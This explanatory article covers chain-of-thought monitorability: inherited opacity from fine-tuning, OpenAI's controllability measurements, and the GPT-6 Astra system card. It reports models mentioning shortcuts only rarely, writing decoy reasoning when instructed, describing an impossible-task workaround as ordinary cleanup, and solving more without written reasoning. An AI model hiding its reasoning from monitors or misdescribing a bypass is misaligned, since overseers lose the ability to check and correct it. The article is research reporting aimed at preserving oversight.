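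Redwood Research worries that a later model may inherit unmonitorable reasoning from an earlier one, since OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on their predecessors' outputs. Suppose a grader scored an earlier model's reasoning, and the model learned to mention a shortcut in only 10% of the attempts that used it. A new model that imitates those transcripts perfectly will do the same. If the developer then rewards the new model only for passing the tests, that reward won't encourage it to mention the shortcut more often. The developer could still truthfully report that no grader had ever scored the new model's reasoning.

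Redwood adds that the original damage may be very hard to find later. Greenblatt raises a related possibility. Some of the examples developers use to start a model off before reinforcement learning may show a model that has clearly done some reasoning without writing it down, and the new model may learn to do the same across many tasks.

A commenter on Redwood's review suggested that imitating an earlier model's reasoning could do harm even if that reasoning was perfectly monitorable, because it might teach the new model that reasoning should look nice. The commenter was unsure how much this matters. Without such examples, the model might start out reasoning in the style of its ordinary answers, which could be just as bad. The commenter guessed that the effect is small if the fine-tuning comes before the main training and does not cause wider changes in behaviour. Inheritance is a plausible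 route, but neither Redwood nor the commenter offers a measurement, and nobody has publicly established how important it is.

### Reasoning written to order

People can tell a model to write its answer in lower case or avoid a certain word. If the model can follow the same instruction in its chain of thought, it has some control over how its reasoning reads. OpenAI calls this ability controllability and measured it in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026.

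The researchers built more than 13,000 tasks by pairing questions from established benchmarks with instructions about the chain of thought. The benchmarks cover science, general knowledge, software tool use and programming. A model might have to answer a science question while keeping a relevant keyword out of its reasoning or adding a given word to every sentence. Its score is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction.

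All 13 models did badly, with scores between 0.1% and 15.4%. They had understood the instructions, since they often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to comply, and then kept failing. Telling them they were being monitored raised the scores slightly. An automated search found prompts that increased control, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

Among open-weight models, larger ones had somewhat more control than smaller ones, though the advantage levelled off. Longer reasoning reduced control, and so did reinforcement learning. The score of one 7-billion-parameter model fell by more than a factor of ten as it trained on mathematics. OpenAI did not know why controllability was so low or whether it would stay low in more capable models.

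OpenAI plotted each model's control over its reasoning beside its control over its answers. The gap between the two is one measure of how much the reasoning behaves like an output. If a model followed an instruction in 95% of its answers and 5% of its chains of thought, the gap would be 90 points, and the reasoning would be a very different kind of text from the answer. A gap of zero would mean the model could control both equally well. Interpreting the gap this way is an inference. OpenAI uses controllability as an early warning that models may be learning to shape or hide their reasoning.

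Another limit of the measure is that it tests only whether a model can change its reasoning when asked, and training can change the reasoning even if the model lacks that ability. A model that can't avoid a keyword on request may still stop using it over thousands of updates that penalise the keyword. OpenAI similarly warns that direct optimisation pressure could reduce monitorability even if controllability stays low. A wide gap therefore shows that the model can't easily change its reasoning on request, but not that training has left the reasoning unchanged.

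OpenAI began publishing controllability scores for new models in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). GPT-5.4 Thinking followed the instruction in 0.3% of 10,000-character chains of thought, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that better reasoning had probably not made the model more able to control its chain of thought. Monitorability was fairly steady, slightly better than for GPT-5.2 Thinking and somewhat worse than for the older GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5.4 Thinking was one of the models whose reasoning some graders had read by accident.

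### GPT-6 Astra

Six months later, on 3 September, OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with its most capable model. The card reports a large rise in controllability and a substantial fall in monitorability. The table compares Astra with two earlier models on chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. The last two columns are calculated from the first.

| Model | Follows the instruction | Implied rate per 100 tokens | Largest possible gap from control of answers |
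|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 67% | 98.3 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 83% | 83.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 95% | 39.1 points |

The implied rate treats a typical chain of thought as ten stretches of 100 tokens, each with the same independent chance of following the instruction. For Astra, this gives 0.95^10, or about 0.6. Independence is a crude assumption, because a model may ignore the instruction from start to finish. But the calculation shows why scores at different lengths are not comparable, including Astra's 60.9% and GPT-5.4 Thinking's 0.3% on longer texts.

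The last column follows because no model can follow an instruction in more than 100% of its answers. If all three models control their answers almost perfectly, the gap has shrunk from about 98 points to 39. By this measure, Astra's reasoning behaves much more like an output than its predecessors' reasoning did. The increase appeared on all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction that OpenAI reported.

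In one example, models were asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol discussed the instruction in their reasoning but still named William Clark there. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer. Astra's chain of thought was purely a second output, written to follow the instruction, and it played no visible part in producing the answer.

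Astra was also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol when nobody had asked it to shape its reasoning. OpenAI tested both models on evaluations that Guan and colleagues had developed, with Sol as the monitor. For most lengths of reasoning, the monitor did worse with Astra's chains of thought than with Sol's. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter reasoning, which often omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed and was more often empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the gap largely closed when both models wrote longer chains of thought of similar length.

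Length does not fully explain why Astra's reasoning was harder to read than Sol's, because the difference remained at longer matched lengths in two tests, one with health questions and one about destructive actions. The researchers had made a change that shifted Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning seemed unrelated to that change. In the impossible programming tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more openly described it as bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not consider Astra's milder wording necessarily deliberate.

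A monitor that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra than with Sol. Some of that improvement came from quirks of the tests, but in the same health test Astra's final answers acknowledged the inserted information more often. The answers had become more open while the reasoning had become less open, which would be odd if the only change were that the reasoning had become more like the answers. The more open answers didn't make up for the less open reasoning, because a monitor that saw everything generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

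Although Astra is less monitorable, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

The UK AI Security Institute also tested Astra, and OpenAI published the results in the system card. Astra followed instructions about its reasoning in 93% of the institute's samples, compared with 48% for Sol, though its control declined over longer stretches. The institute could generally understand the reasoning, but found it more compressed than that of the two earlier models, with more unclear phrases.

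The institute also tested how well each model could solve mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. Astra had a 50% success rate on problems that take people 30.9 minutes, while Sol had the same rate on problems that take people 3.6 minutes. Astra's result may be too high if it had seen some of the problems in training, and the institute had little time for its tests. A real increase near this size would still matter for monitoring, because the model could do much more of its work without writing it down.

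### What might have caused the change

As of September 2026, OpenAI was still investigating why Astra had so much control over its reasoning. It was "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading of the chain of thought, and quite confident that changes in the model's architecture did not explain the difference. It had found that control rose with the ability to solve tasks without written reasoning, and that Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, the opposite of what happened to the small mathematics model in March.

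A correlation like this doesn't establish what causes what. A model that can do more without writing is freer to write something else, which would explain the sunlit desk. But some other part of training could have increased both abilities. Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, went further than the system card in a comment quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. He wrote that OpenAI believed the fall in monitorability came from a jump in intelligence, not from direct pressure on the chain of thought or architectural changes.

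Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a broader explanation in *An Alien Mind* (2026), which *Astra is hard to monitor* also quotes. He writes that models are getting better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning, and that better initial training has made them much smarter when they don't write out their reasoning. He adds that reasoning is increasingly mixed with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems, and that developers have to supervise many of those interactions, "thus blurring the boundary we aim to preserve".

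That last factor resembles Greenblatt's concern about thinking in the output. An agent may work out a plan in a message to another agent, and the developer can't leave the message unscored just because it contains reasoning. Pachocki lists this factor among several and doesn't estimate how much of Astra's decline it explains.

*Astra is hard to monitor* says that greater capability explains a large part of the decline but probably not all of it. The fall was larger than earlier trends would suggest, and the post's author knows of nobody who predicted it. The author also finds it suspicious that reinforcement learning now increases control, when it used to reduce it. Another possible cause is recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model process the same text several times before writing, but OpenAI says Astra's use of it had little effect. These are reasons to keep looking for another cause,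 but they don't identify one, and a trend based on a few models is weak evidence of how large the next change should be.

Astra's case therefore can't show that output rewards or inherited transcripts made its reasoning less informative. But it is evidence that monitorability can fall substantially even when a developer believes it has kept direct grading to an insignificant level. Direct grading is one of several sources of pressure on the text, and part of the decline may not come from such pressure, since a model that needs fewer written steps leaves less to read.

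OpenAI is looking for ways to reverse the rise in control, training methods that encourage monitorability without rewarding obfuscation, and alternatives such as monitoring a model's internal activations. It says it will not accept a further decline beyond a limit, which the system card does not specify, unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour in training carries over to other situations.
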